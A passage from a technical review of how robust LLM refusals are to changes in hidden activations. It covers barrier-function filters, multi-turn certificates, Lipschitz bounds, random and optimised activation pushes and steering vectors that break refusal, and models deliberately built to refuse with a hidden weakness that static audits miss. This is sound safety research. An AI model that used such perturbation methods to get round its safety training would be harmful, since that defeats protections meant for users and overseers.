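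Compliance rates fell almost to zero on nine standard attacks. Tran and colleagues had used the same attacks, with different harmful requests, to build the training data. An adaptive attack optimised against the defended model succeeded much more often.

| Model | Standard attacks: unfiltered | Standard attacks: filtered | Adaptive attack: unfiltered | Adaptive attack: filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
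| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70% | 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74% | 20% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72% | 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62% | 25% |

Stronger corrections protected better against the adaptive attack but made the model less useful. At the strongest setting for Qwen2-1.5B, the compliance rate under that attack fell to about 3 percent, but the refusal rate on a test of harmless prompts rose to 77 percent, and the score on a general knowledge test fell from 56 to 38 percent.

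The theorem behind the method could not have prevented the adaptive attack's successes, because its guarantee covers only the learned score. It states that if the controller can move the activation arbitrarily over one short step, the corrected movement satisfies the barrier condition. An attacker can still look for activations that score as safe while the model writes harmful text. Tran and colleagues say that the guarantee depends on the learned barrier capturing the intended property.

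### A filter that keeps its distance

A system can satisfy a barrier condition while sitting almost on the boundary, where a slight error in the score is enough to make it unsafe. In October 2026 Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, proposed a filter that keeps a fixed clearance. Their score is

h = γ − toxicity

where a classifier supplies the toxicity and γ is the threshold above which text counts as toxic. The filter has to keep h above a clearance ε and restore it to a higher target level, h_c, whenever it drops below that level.

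To do this they use a barrier Lyapunov function:

V(h) = log(h / (h − ε))

V is small far from the edge and grows without limit as h approaches the clearance ε, so a path along which V stays bounded never reaches that clearance and stays away from the edge. With ε = 0.1, V is 0.11 at h = 1, 0.69 at h = 0.2, 2.4 at h = 0.11 and 4.6 at h = 0.101.

The filter enforces this condition:

dV/dt ≤ −β(V − V(h_c))

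where β sets the speed of recovery. V can't be made to fall all the way to zero, because toxicity is never negative and h therefore never exceeds γ. The condition instead makes any excess of V over V(h_c) shrink at least as fast as e^(−βt). V then never rises above its starting value or V(h_c), whichever is larger. Since a lower V means a higher h, it follows that

h(t) ≥ min{h(0), h_c}

The paper's simulations use ε = 0.1, h_c = 0.3 and β = 2. With these values and a starting point of h = 0.2, V starts at 0.69 and its target is 0.41, an excess of 0.29. After one unit of time the excess is at most 0.04, so h has risen to at least 0.28 without ever dropping below 0.2.

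The controller can change only the first token's embedding, whereas the classifier scores the last token. Changing the first token therefore affects how quickly h speeds up or slows down before it affects h itself, so the proof also limits how the system may start. If h starts above h_c, it must not be falling too fast, and if it starts below, it must already be rising fast enough.

#### The disturbance budget

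Singh and colleagues also calculate how much error in the control signal the guarantee can survive. Below h_c, the filter requires h to rise at a rate that depends on h. This rate is zero at both ends of the range from ε to h_c and has a peak in between, which is about 0.117 for the settings above. If L is the largest effect that a unit of control error can have on the quantity the filter regulates, the budget in their simulations is

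δ* = 0.117 / L

Up to δ*, the guaranteed floor falls gradually as the error grows. If L were 1, an error of 0.05 would lower the floor from 0.3 to about 0.27, provided h started above that level. Beyond 0.117, the proof guarantees no floor above ε. An engineer who knows the size of the error in advance can keep the original floor by tightening the filter's condition. These guarantees cover only errors in the control signal. Singh and colleagues also sketch an argument about errors in the model of the transformer, but they do not claim a theorem.

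The disturbance budget is the part of their work most like a latent margin, since it limits how large a disturbance can be while the system stays safe. But it applies to the model and filter together, and only to disturbances that enter through the filter's channel.

#### What the simulations found

The simulated transformer had one attention head and two tokens, each a point on a circle. Over 150 undisturbed trials, the new filter's median closest approach to the toxicity threshold was 0.340, compared with 0.080 for an ordinary barrier filter. Neither filter let the system cross the threshold. However, the new filter breached its clearance of 0.1 in 1.3 percent of trials, which the theorem rules out. The theorem assumes a controller that acts continuously, but the simulation updated it in steps, which Singh and colleagues suspect caused the breaches. They have not yet tested this with smaller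 steps.

The new filter used about 56 times as much control effort as the ordinary one to keep the extra distance (24.2 against 0.43). Under adversarial disturbances of size 0.10, the system crossed the toxicity threshold in 18 percent of trials with the new filter and 55 percent with the ordinary one. It breached the new filter's clearance in 42 percent. At size 0.20, it crossed the threshold in 65 percent of trials with the new filter and 78 percent with the ordinary one, so the gap between them shrank from 37 percentage points to 13.

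The comparison also favours the new filter because Singh and colleagues ran the ordinary filter with its boundary at h = 0, which required no clearance. Moving that boundary to h = 0.1 would, in theory, have guaranteed the same clearance as the new filter. The simulations therefore don't separate the benefit of the barrier Lyapunov function from the benefit of a stricter target.

#### From the simulation to a deployed model

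The theory treats depth as continuous time and leaves out causal masking (which stops a token from drawing on later ones), finite precision and the random sampling of tokens. It puts no limit on the size of the control, and the required correction grows without bound where the first token has little influence on the score. The classifier must also be twice differentiable. Many real classifiers are not, so the filter would need a smooth substitute. If the substitute's score is always within 0.03 of the original's, a margin of 0.1 on the substitute guarantees a margin of at least 0.07 on the original. Singh and colleagues make no claims about deployed language models and leave testing on GPT-2 to future work.

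Even if a version of the filter worked on a modern model, it would not measure how robustly the model refuses, because the filter itself creates the margin in the classifier's score. It would enforce the same margin on a model with no safety training. Two models could both keep h above 0.1 with the filter on, even if one of them would comply after a much smaller change to its activations with the filter off.

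### A certificate for whole conversations

A user who gets a refusal can keep trying in later messages. Suppose a model in any safe state has at least a 95 percent chance of staying safe for one more turn, whatever the user sends within some limit. Multiplying these chances gives a lower bound of about 60 percent for staying safe through ten turns and about 36 percent through twenty. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, look for a better bound by tracking how close the conversation has come to being unsafe.

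The conversation's state is a vector computed from the dialogue so far, and the margin is the distance from that state to the unsafe region. A system has (α, β)-safety persistence if, for every safe state and every allowed message, the next state has a probability of at least β of being safe and keeping at least a fraction 1 − α of the current margin.

With α = 0.1, a conversation that meets this condition on every turn keeps at least the following share of its original margin:

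| Turn | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin kept | 100% | 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% | 59% |

The probability of meeting the condition five turns in a row is at least β⁵, or about 0.90 if β is 0.98. In general, the model stays safe for k turns with probability at least βᵏ. This bound does not depend on α, because the definition requires the same β however small the margin becomes. It would be the same even if the margin halved every turn and fell to about 3 percent of its original size after five turns. Requiring the same β at every margin is a strong assumption, since one would expect a conversation near the boundary to be easier to push across it.

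Liu and colleagues present βᵏ as an improvement on pᵏ, where p is the worst-case chance of staying safe for one turn. But every turn that meets the persistence condition is also a safe turn, so β can't be larger than p if both are true worst cases over the same states and messages. For LLaMA-2-7B they report a β of 0.79 and a p of 0.78. The larger β must come from how they estimated the two numbers.

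To estimate α and β, they group conversation states into clusters and sample 100 pairs from each cluster, each consisting of a safe state and a slightly altered message. The model answers each message, and they record whether the new state is safe and how much of the margin remains. They set α so that about 95 percent of the safe samples keep at least 1 − α of their margin. They estimate β as the share of all samples that were safe and met this limit, using the lower end of the confidence interval to allow for sampling error. This procedure keeps β low even for an excellent model. If all 100 samples were safe, about 95 would count, so the lower end of the interval would be a little under 0.9 and the five-turn bound below 0.6.

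Sampling also weakens the guarantee. The definition covers every safe state and every allowed message, but 100 samples mostly show typical cases and can miss a rare bad message. The confidence interval accounts for the number of samples but doesn't correct for that omission.

The full method also gives each cluster its own safety rate and allows for moves between clusters. Liu and colleagues tested it on six models from 2024 or earlier, allowing changes of up to five characters per message. They compared the bounds with the share of 100 conversations that stayed safe for five turns as the requests escalated from harmless to harmful.

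| Model | Simple bound p⁵ | Full bound | Observed share safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.46 |

The observed shares of conversations that remained safe are all above the lower bounds, but such low bounds are hard to violate. After twenty turns, the bound for LLaMA-2-7B is 2 percent, while 22 percent of the conversations remained safe. The certificate also doesn't cover the escalating requests, because it applies to small changes to the characters in a message, not to changes in its meaning.

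This margin isn't a latent margin either, because Liu and colleagues computed the conversation states with a separate sentence encoder, a small model that turns text into vectors, and did not examine the chat models' activations. This let them include closed models such as GPT-4o, but the encoder's vector for a conversation could be far from the unsafe region even when the chat model's activations are close to the point where refusal fails.

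### Lipschitz certificates

Liu and colleagues also show how to prove persistence without sampling, by bounding how far a message, the model's response and the ordinary drift of conversation could move the state in one turn and checking that the bound is less than the margin. They concede that in many practical settings the movement is too large and the proof gives β = 0.

This is a version of an older argument. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input, so L measures its greatest sensitivity. If a refusal score is above its threshold by some margin, no perturbation can flip the decision while

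margin > L × perturbation size

In the two-number example from the background section, the score was 20 and its sensitivity was the length of w, 5. The certificate therefore rules out a flip for any push shorter than 20/5 = 4. This equals the actual distance to the boundary, as it does for any linear score.

When a classifier chooses the highest of several scores, the margin is the winner's lead over the runner-up. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, derive the condition for this case while studying image classifiers. To erase a lead of 3 with the smallest total change, the winner must fall by 1.5 and the runner-up rise by 1.5. The length of that change is 3/√2, or about 2.1. The certificate thus becomes

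lead > √2 × L × perturbation size

With a lead of 3 and L = 10, it rules out a flip for perturbations smaller than about 0.21.

For a deep network, L is hard to bound tightly. The usual method multiplies together upper bounds on each layer's sensitivity, which assumes that every layer amplifies the same perturbation as much as it can. Suppose one layer doubles the first number of an activation and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they leave the activation unchanged, so their true sensitivity is 1, but each layer's bound is 2 and the product is 4. With 28 layers alternating in this way, the true sensitivity is still 1, while the product is 2²⁸, or about 268 million.

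Lipschitz bounds give much weaker guarantees for real transformers. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) reports a training method that limits these bounds. A model with 145 million weights and a bound below 10 reached 21 percent accuracy on internet text. Matching the ordinary baseline's 39.4 percent raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴. With a bound that large, a lead of 10 would be certified only against perturbations smaller than about 10⁻²⁶³. The model may be far less sensitive than the bound implies, but a stronger certificate would require proof of that.

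Turning the bound into a probability does not help. Kalita and Singh examine a formula that limits the chance of a flip to 2 × L × size / lead, or to 1 if that is smaller. When this limit is below 1, the ordinary certificate already rules out a flip. Otherwise the limit is 1, which gives no information.

Kalita and Singh replace L with measurements. They apply six mild changes, such as a slight blur or a two-degree rotation, to a set of calibration images and record how far the classifier's scores move. They use these movements to choose a threshold, and they certify a new image if its lead exceeds that threshold. For images drawn from the same source as the calibration set, the chance that an image is certified and then flips is at most a level chosen in advance. At a level of 5 percent, the method certified 23 percent of images across 84 runs, and 0.02 percent of all images were certified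 and then flipped. When they corrupted the test images, the method certified less than 1 percent of them.

Researchers could calibrate a similar threshold for refusal by adding random perturbations to a model's activations and recording how much its preference for refusing changes. The guarantee would hold on average for prompts and perturbations like those in the calibration set, but it would not cover perturbations optimised to make the model comply.

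## Experiments that push hidden states until refusal fails

No certificate yet gives a latent margin for a working chat model, so researchers learn about it from experiments in which they alter a model's activations while it runs and then read its answers. Few researchers search for the smallest change that makes a refusal fail. Most choose one size of change, apply it to many prompts and count the refusals that fail, which gives one point on the curve of compliance rate against size. These points can be compared only if the sizes are in the same unit, and the papers use several units.

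### Random pushes at every layer

In *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space* (2026), the final version of their 2025 preprint, Gu, Huang and colleagues tested 12 open models on 100 prompts from AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests. They added random noise to the hidden states of one layer at a time, repeating this before each new token, and used another language model to judge the answers. They tested every intermediate layer, which produced 43,200 answers.

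In their results below, the worst-layer rate is the compliance rate at the most vulnerable layer, and the any-layer rate is the share of prompts for which refusal failed at one or more layers.

| Model | No push | Worst layer | Any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, base | 46% | 59% | 96% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12% | 47% | 94% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, base | 26% | 63% | 85% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 11% | 43% | 80% |
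| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 49% | 66% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18% | 42% | 92% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 6% | 23% | 52% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 11% | 33% | 77% |

The other four, reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, reached 43 to 66 percent at the worst layer and 93 to 100 percent at any layer.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers, so its any-layer rate could be high even if single pushes rarely worked. If each push worked on a tenth of the prompts, independently of the others, at least one push would work on 97 percent of them (1 − 0.9³²). Judge errors also accumulate across layers. If the judge wrongly flagged 5 percent of safe answers, again independently, a model that never complied would have an any-layer rate of 81 percent. Gu and colleagues' judge, QwQ-32B, agreed with human labels on 79 of 100 answers from a Qwen model, but they do not say whether it flagged too many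 answers or too few.

In practice, prompts that failed at one layer tended to fail at many others, which suggests that some refusals are weaker than others. Even so, half of the prompts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed at some layer but not at the worst one.

Gu and colleagues also compare the chat models with their base versions, which have not been trained to follow instructions or refuse. The researchers find that the two differ much less under perturbation and infer that ordinary tests overestimate the robustness of chat models. The any-layer rates converge partly because they are all near 100 percent, which leaves little room for them to differ. At the worst layer, the gap between the base and chat versions shrinks only from 31 points to 24 for Llama-3.1-8B, and it grows from 15 points to 20 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

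Besides judging the new answers, Gu and colleagues measured how likely the original safe answer remained after a push. They used the negative log-likelihood:

NLL = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

where each p is the probability the model gives to the next token of that answer. For a refusal of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, the NLL is 2.1. If a push lowers every probability to 0.7, it rises to 7.1. The measure needs no judge and registers changes too small to alter the answer. Random pushes raised it in all four models for which they plot it. But the NLL also rises when the model refuses in different words, so it can't show on its own that refusal is weakening.

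#### Variation between seeds and runs

The worst-layer rate depends heavily on which random noise is used. With three random seeds, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 42, 56 and 65 percent at its worst layer, while its any-layer rate stayed between 92 and 98 percent. Gu and colleagues conclude that some directions harm refusal much more than others. They use one seed for all their main results, and for this model it is the seed with the lowest worst-layer rate. Some of the spread may be sampling error, since a rate near one half from 100 prompts has a standard error of 5 points and the worst-layer rate is the highest of 32 such rates.

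The figures also vary between experiments. For the same Llama model, the worst-layer rate is 42 percent in the main results, 41 percent in a comparison with gradient-based pushes, 48 percent in a layer-by-layer plot and 35 percent in an experiment on retraining. Differences in answer length may explain part of this variation, because the rates rise as the model writes more tokens under the push. For Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the worst layer before any retraining is layer 19 in one experiment and layer 14 in another, which makes it harder to interpret reports that retraining moves the worst layer.

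#### Aimed pushes

In the gradient-based version, Gu and colleagues replaced the noise with a direction computed to favour compliance. The worst-layer rate rose from 45 to 74 percent for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and from 41 to 82 percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It fell from 69 to 64 percent for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which refuses much less to begin with.

Both kinds of push had the same length, so this comparison shows that direction matters but does not give either margin. Finding the margins would have required shrinking the aimed push until it did no better than noise. The paper also compares how steeply the NLL rises in the two directions. The slopes differ by a factor of about 2.4, far below the roughly 64 that a flat boundary would allow in 4,096 dimensions. But the paper measures both slopes at the lowest point of the curve, where any slope is close to zero, so the ratio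 is weak evidence about the distance to the boundary.

Gu and colleagues also report that random pushes combine well with GCG, an automated search for text that makes a model comply. Of the three chat models they tested this way, however, only the Qwen model shows a clear gain over random pushes alone. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the any-layer rate was 14 percent with GCG alone, 92 percent with random pushes alone, and 93 percent with both. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the rate fell from 94 percent with random pushes alone to 86 percent with both.

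### A push as long as the activation

Gu and colleagues' pushes have a relative size of 1 because of how they rescale the random noise z:

δ = μ + σ · (z − mean of z) / (spread of z)

where μ and σ are the mean and the standard deviation of the numbers in the activation h. The result has the same mean and spread as h. The squared length of any list of d numbers is d(μ² + σ²), so δ and h must have equal lengths.

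For h = (3, 4), the mean is 3.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Only two pairs of numbers have that mean and standard deviation, (3, 4) and (4, 3), and both have length 5, like h. When h has thousands of numbers, countless vectors share its mean and standard deviation. If the mean is small compared with the standard deviation, nearly all of these vectors are close to perpendicular to h. Adding one to h then makes the activation about 41 percent longer and turns it by about 45 degrees.

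Matching the mean and spread does not ensure that the push stays "within the model's natural latent space", although Gu and colleagues say the rescaling keeps it there. Randomly shuffling an activation's numbers would also preserve both statistics, but the resulting vector would no longer represent anything the model had computed.

Rescaling keeps the text coherent in some models. Without it, the average perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers, a measure of how improbable their tokens are, rose from 886 to over 600,000. With it, the average was 702. Rescaling made little difference for the Qwen models. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each of d activation values has a length of about √d (64 when d is 4,096), regardless of the length of the model's activations. The same noise could therefore overwhelm one model's activations and barely change another's.

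### Steering vectors that lower refusal by accident

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) studied whether harmless steering, which developers use to change a model's style or language, also weakens refusal. As a baseline, they added random vectors, each at one layer, to the tokens of both the prompt and the answer. The vectors' lengths ranged from 0.25 to 2 times the average activation at that layer.

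Their main test used 1,000 random vectors and 100 harmful prompts, all of which the models refused without steering. They chose vector sizes that left the models' general abilities nearly intact. For Llama-3.1-8B, a size of 0.75 lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than one percent, and the model complied 4.6 percent of the time. Qwen2.5-7B, at size 0.5, complied 3.8 percent of the time. Across the models and prompts they tested, random steering raised compliance to between 1 and 13 percent.

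The Llama result gives a rough estimate of the worst-case margin. In 4,096 dimensions, the component of a random push of size 0.75 along any fixed direction has a standard deviation of 0.75/64, or about 0.012. If the boundary were flat and all prompts had the same margin, a 4.6 percent crossing rate would put the boundary about 1.7 standard deviations away. A push of relative size 0.02 aimed straight at the boundary would then be enough to cross it. Margins clearly vary between prompts, since the compliance rate was 13 percent for prompts about fraud and 0.1 percent for those about economic harm. Under the same assumptions, those rates correspond to margins of about 0.013 and 0.036. If the boundary is curved, all three margin estimates could be well off.

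#### Features with harmless meanings

Korznikov and colleagues then steered Llama-3.1-8B with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. The features are these vectors, and many correspond to recognisable concepts. On a single prompt, features produced compliance 1 to 4 percentage points more often than random vectors. Across all 100 prompts, features produced compliance 4.6 percent of the time, the same rate as random vectors, although the features were applied at a somewhat later layer. The abstract's claim that features have comparable harmful potential is therefore better supported than the conclusion's claim that they are "even more dangerous".

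Some of the most effective features had harmless-sounding labels such as "brand identity". A feature that overcame the model's refusal of one prompt usually failed on others, so a developer can't establish that a steering vector is safe by testing it on a few prompts. The paper reports inconsistent results for the strongest feature, which overcame refusals on 49 of the 100 prompts according to the text and 35 according to a caption. Its conclusion also gives overall rates of 10 and 11 percent, while the main results give 3.8 and 4.6 percent, perhaps because some figures were left over from an earlier version.

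#### Does the refusal direction explain it?

A random or harmless vector might weaken refusal because part of it points against the refusal direction. Korznikov and colleagues reject this explanation because the harmful features had cosine similarities near zero with a known refusal direction. Li, Fastowski and colleagues, in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), found that steering vectors built from contrasting examples of a behaviour could raise the success rate of attacks by up to 57 percent or lower it by up to 50 percent. They attribute these changes to the vectors' overlap with the directions that control refusal.

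The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a large enough vector can weaken refusal even if its cosine with the refusal direction is near zero. With a cosine of −0.03 and a relative size of 0.75, a vector moves the activation against refusal by 0.75 × 0.03, or about 0.02 of the activation's length, which is as much as the rough estimate above requires. Korznikov and colleagues also found that averaging successful random vectors produced a vector that worked on other prompts about four times as often as a random one. Averaging cancels whatever the vectors do not share, so they probably had a useful component in common, even if it was a small part of each.

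Overlap with the refusal direction probably does not fully explain why steering vectors reduce safety. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes earlier work in which a steering vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction predicted how much the vector reduced safety, but removing that direction from the vector did not fully restore safety. This fits the evidence that refusal depends on several directions.

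A push can also reduce the margin without ending the refusal. In *Steering Externalities* (2026), steering vectors learned from benign data, for purposes such as producing well-formed JSON, made the usual openings of a refusal less likely and attacks written in ordinary text more successful. Li and colleagues report that steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards "Self-Awareness" raised compliance from 4 to 42 percent, and that adding a simple attack to the prompt raised it to 80 percent.

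### Converting the sizes to one scale

A push perpendicular to an activation turns it by arctan(r), where r is the push's length divided by the activation's. At r = 0.06, the size Jiang and colleagues used against models built to refuse with little margin, the turn is 3.4 degrees. At 0.24 it is 13.5 degrees. At 0.5 and 0.75, the sizes Korznikov and colleagues used, it is 27 and 37 degrees, and at 1, the size Gu and colleagues used, it is 45 degrees.

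Angles are useful because, after normalisation, each layer responds mainly to an activation's direction. The arctan formula holds only for pushes perpendicular to the activation, and random pushes are nearly perpendicular. A push that points partly against the activation can turn it further, up to arcsin(r) if r is below 1. This maximum is only slightly larger than the arctan value at r = 0.24 (13.9 degrees instead of 13.5), but much larger at r = 0.75 (49 degrees instead of 37). A push along the activation does not turn it.

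If each of an activation's d numbers can change by at most ε, the total change can have a length of up to ε√d. A push made from the signs of a gradient reaches this maximum because it changes every number by ε. √d is about 60 for an activation of 3,584 numbers, 64 for 4,096 and 91 for 8,192, so the same ε allows a longer push in a wider model.

The size of the change also depends on what ε is a percentage of. Suppose a paper allows each of an activation's 4,096 numbers to change by up to 1 percent. If that means 1 percent of the numbers' root mean square (their typical size), the factor √d cancels and the relative size of the change is at most 0.01, a turn of 0.6 degrees. If it means 1 percent of the activation's length, the relative size can reach 0.64, a turn of 33 degrees.

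Results for the same model can differ widely even on a common scale. Korznikov and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied 4.6 percent of the time under random pushes of 37 degrees, while Gu and colleagues found 42 percent under pushes of 45 degrees. The eight-degree difference is unlikely to explain the gap. Gu and colleagues reported the worst of 32 layers, and their judge counted 18 percent of answers as compliance even without a push. Korznikov and colleagues averaged over 1,000 vectors at one layer, and compliance without a push was zero. The two studies also used different prompts and judges.

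### The same push at two sites

A push's relative size depends on where in a layer it is applied. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) compared pushes to the residual stream with pushes to the separate outputs that each layer adds to it. Their pushes strengthened refusal instead of weakening it, on prompts that contained a jailbreak (text written to get around a model's safety training).

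In Mistral-7B, pushes to the residual stream and to the attention output had similar effects when Bosco and Srinivasan applied the same vector at the same absolute size. Compliance fell from 98 percent to 23 percent with the push in the residual stream and to 15 percent with it in the attention output, a difference within the margin of error. In Falcon-Mamba, a model without attention, compliance was 6 percent for both sites. Pushes to Mistral-7B's residual stream had seemed useless when compared by relative size, because at 0.25 the model produced only broken text, while it tolerated much larger relative pushes to the attention output. But the residual stream at that layer has a length of 22 and the attention output a length of only 0.79, so the same relative size means a push 28 times as long in the residual stream.

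This is expected, because a vector added to the attention output is then added to the residual stream. Comparing vectors only by their size relative to the activations at each place can make one place look far more sensitive than the other, even though the resulting sum is the same.

RWKV-6, a recurrent model, does not fit this pattern. Each of its blocks adds two outputs to the residual stream, one from time-mix, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and one from channel-mix, which works on one token at a time. Without a push, 19 of 40 jailbreak prompts (47.5 percent) succeeded.

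| Site | Length of activation | Relative size | Absolute size | Success, push along refusal direction | Success, random push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 519 | 4 | 2,076 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Time-mix output | 27 | 0.25 | 6.8 | 17.5% | 82.5% |
| Channel-mix output | 54 | 0.25 | 13.5 | 7.5% | 15.0% |

A push of length 6.8 at the time-mix output greatly changed the model's behaviour, while one about 300 times as long in the residual stream changed nothing. The residual stream received the larger push on either scale, so units can't explain the difference. Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that the refusal direction measured in the residual stream is a "dead readout", visible there but without effect. However, the random push had no effect either, and a perpendicular push of relative size 4 should turn the activation by 76 degrees. It is surprising that any model would still write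 coherent text after that. Comparing the next block's activations with and without the push would show whether the change reached it.

### What controls and coherence checks rule out

The time-mix result shows why experimenters need random controls. If Bosco and Srinivasan had tested only the refusal direction, they could have concluded that the time-mix output specifically controls refusal. But the random push changed the success rate by just as much, from 47.5 to 82.5 percent, so the site is sensitive to pushes in general, and the refusal direction differs only in moving the rate the opposite way.

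A single random vector makes a poor control, as the spread across Gu and colleagues' seeds suggests. Korznikov and colleagues' 1,000 vectors give a much better idea of what an arbitrary push does. The control must also change the activation by as much as the intervention does, and experiments that erase a direction can easily miss this. Erasing a random direction from an activation of 4,096 numbers typically removes a component about 1/64 as long as the activation. If the component along the refusal direction is a tenth as long as the activation, erasing it makes a change more than six times as large.

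Adding a control does not fix the errors of a judge that misclassifies damaged text. In a related RWKV-6 experiment, the judge labeled 32.3 percent of answers as compliant after a random intervention, but human raters found compliance in only one of the 17 they examined. After the matching intervention on the refusal direction, the two roughly agreed, with the judge finding compliance in 55 percent of answers and the raters in 61 percent. The judge's errors therefore made the effects of the two interventions look more similar than they were.

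Coherence checks deal with part of this problem by separating compliance from nonsense. Bosco and Srinivasan pushed Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream along the refusal direction at each of eight layers, again to make it resist jailbreaks:

| Relative size at each layer | Judged attack success | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| No push | 27.5% | – |
| 0.02 | 12.5% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 7.5% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 100% | 72.5% |
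| 0.15 | 100% | 0% |

Under a stronger push towards refusal, the model's text broke down, and the judge counted the incoherent text as compliance. Without the last column, the stronger push would seem to make the model comply with everything. Bosco and Srinivasan initially started at 0.25, and so missed the range in which the push worked.

Other studies use the opposite rule. Korznikov and colleagues told their judge to count incoherent answers as safe, so a model that becomes incoherent under a push is scored as if it were still refusing. That is why Falcon3-7B's compliance on one prompt peaked at 3 percent at a push size of 0.75 and then declined. The rule avoids exaggerating the danger, and human checks confirmed that 94 percent of the answers the judge flagged as harmful were harmful. But it also makes low compliance under a large push weak evidence of a wide margin. Reporting the shares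 of refusals, compliant answers and incoherent answers separately would remove the ambiguity.

The checks are crude. Bosco and Srinivasan used two automatic screens for repetitive text, which agreed on 88 percent of 750 answers. Gu and colleagues' perplexity figures catch a complete collapse, but their average for unperturbed Llama answers is 886, which suggests that a few extreme cases dominate the average. Fluent text may also contain nothing harmful. The example Gu and colleagues print of a successful push is a single sentence that announces a guide but gives no instructions.

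Damage can also be missed when answers are short. Bosco and Srinivasan set the strength of their intervention on Falcon-Mamba so that 64-token answers stayed coherent. When they let the model write 256 tokens at the same strength, only 10.5 percent of its answers to the jailbreak prompts passed the screen.

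## Testing the measurement on models built to refuse with little margin

In the experiments described so far, nobody knew the models' margins beforehand, so there was no way to check whether a test had measured them correctly. Jiang and colleagues therefore built three models whose refusals have a known weakness and looked at which tests could detect it.

### The constructed models

Jiang and colleagues made an altered version of each of three small chat models, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B. The altered models answer ordinary questions and refuse harmful requests about as reliably as the originals. However, they usually comply with harmful requests when the researchers add a particular vector, only 6 percent as long as the average activation, at the middle layer. The researchers also made an openly harmful version of each model for reference.

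A safety test can be a static audit, which only observes a model, or an intervention, which changes its activations or weights. The audit gap is the difference between how safe a model appears in static audits and the behaviour an intervention can cause.

### What the static audits missed

The first static audit tested the models' behaviour on 60 harmful requests and 25 harmless prompts. The original models complied with none (Gemma), one (Llama) and eight (Qwen) of the harmful requests, and the constructed models with none, none and three. By this measure, the constructed models seem slightly safer. All six models answered nearly all of the harmless prompts.

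The audit also included 15 simple jailbreak prompts, on which the two Llama models differed. The original complied with none of them and the constructed model with five. Jiang and colleagues attributed this to chance, partly because Gemma showed the opposite difference, and their statistical test gave a p-value of 0.0625. But that is the lowest value the test can give when two models disagree on only five prompts. A later text attack did find a clear difference between the two Llama models, so a longer list of jailbreak prompts might have exposed the weakness without access to activations.

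The second static audit used a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations. Jiang and colleagues trained it to tell refusals from compliant answers in the original model, then applied it unchanged to the constructed one. It separated them almost perfectly in every model. The average gap between its scores for unsafe and safe answers was 0.995 for the original Gemma and 0.994 for the constructed one, and the other pairs of models were just as close.

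This task was easy because the probe read activations from the answer, and refusals and compliant answers use different words. A probe can also read the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Safety Probes*, trained one to predict whether the coming answer would be unsafe. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it gave a higher score to an unsafe case than to a safe one 98 percent of the time. For example, a request for a graphic description of domestic violence scored 0.998 for harmfulness but only 0.069 for the likelihood of an unsafe answer, and the model refused.

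Accurately predicting whether a model will refuse doesn't measure its margin, and probes can also be easy to mislead by changing the activations they read. When Li, Yang and colleagues did this to another set of probes, safe cases scored higher than unsafe ones in all ten configurations they tested.

### What the interventions found

Jiang and colleagues then applied the same interventions to the original and constructed models. In the main test, they searched for a harmful push at the middle layer. The push could be as long as the one the constructed models were built to respond to, but the search was not given that push's direction. Random pushes of the same size served as the control. The table lists the original model's result first and the constructed model's second.

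| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance, no push | 0% → 0% | 2% → 0% | 13% → 5% |
| Compliance, optimised 6% push | 3% → 54% | 9% → 86% | 48% → 82% |
| Compliance, random 6% push | 1% → 0% | 5% → 1% | 12% → 7% |
| Compliance, 6% push in a fixed direction | 0% → 96% | 8% → 83% | 17% → 88% |
| Fine-tuning steps to 80% compliance | 10 → 5 | 16.7 → 5 | 25 → 5 |

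The optimised and random pushes used 100 prompts. The evidence that the constructed models are unusually fragile is that the same search, with the same size limit, succeeded far less often on the original models.

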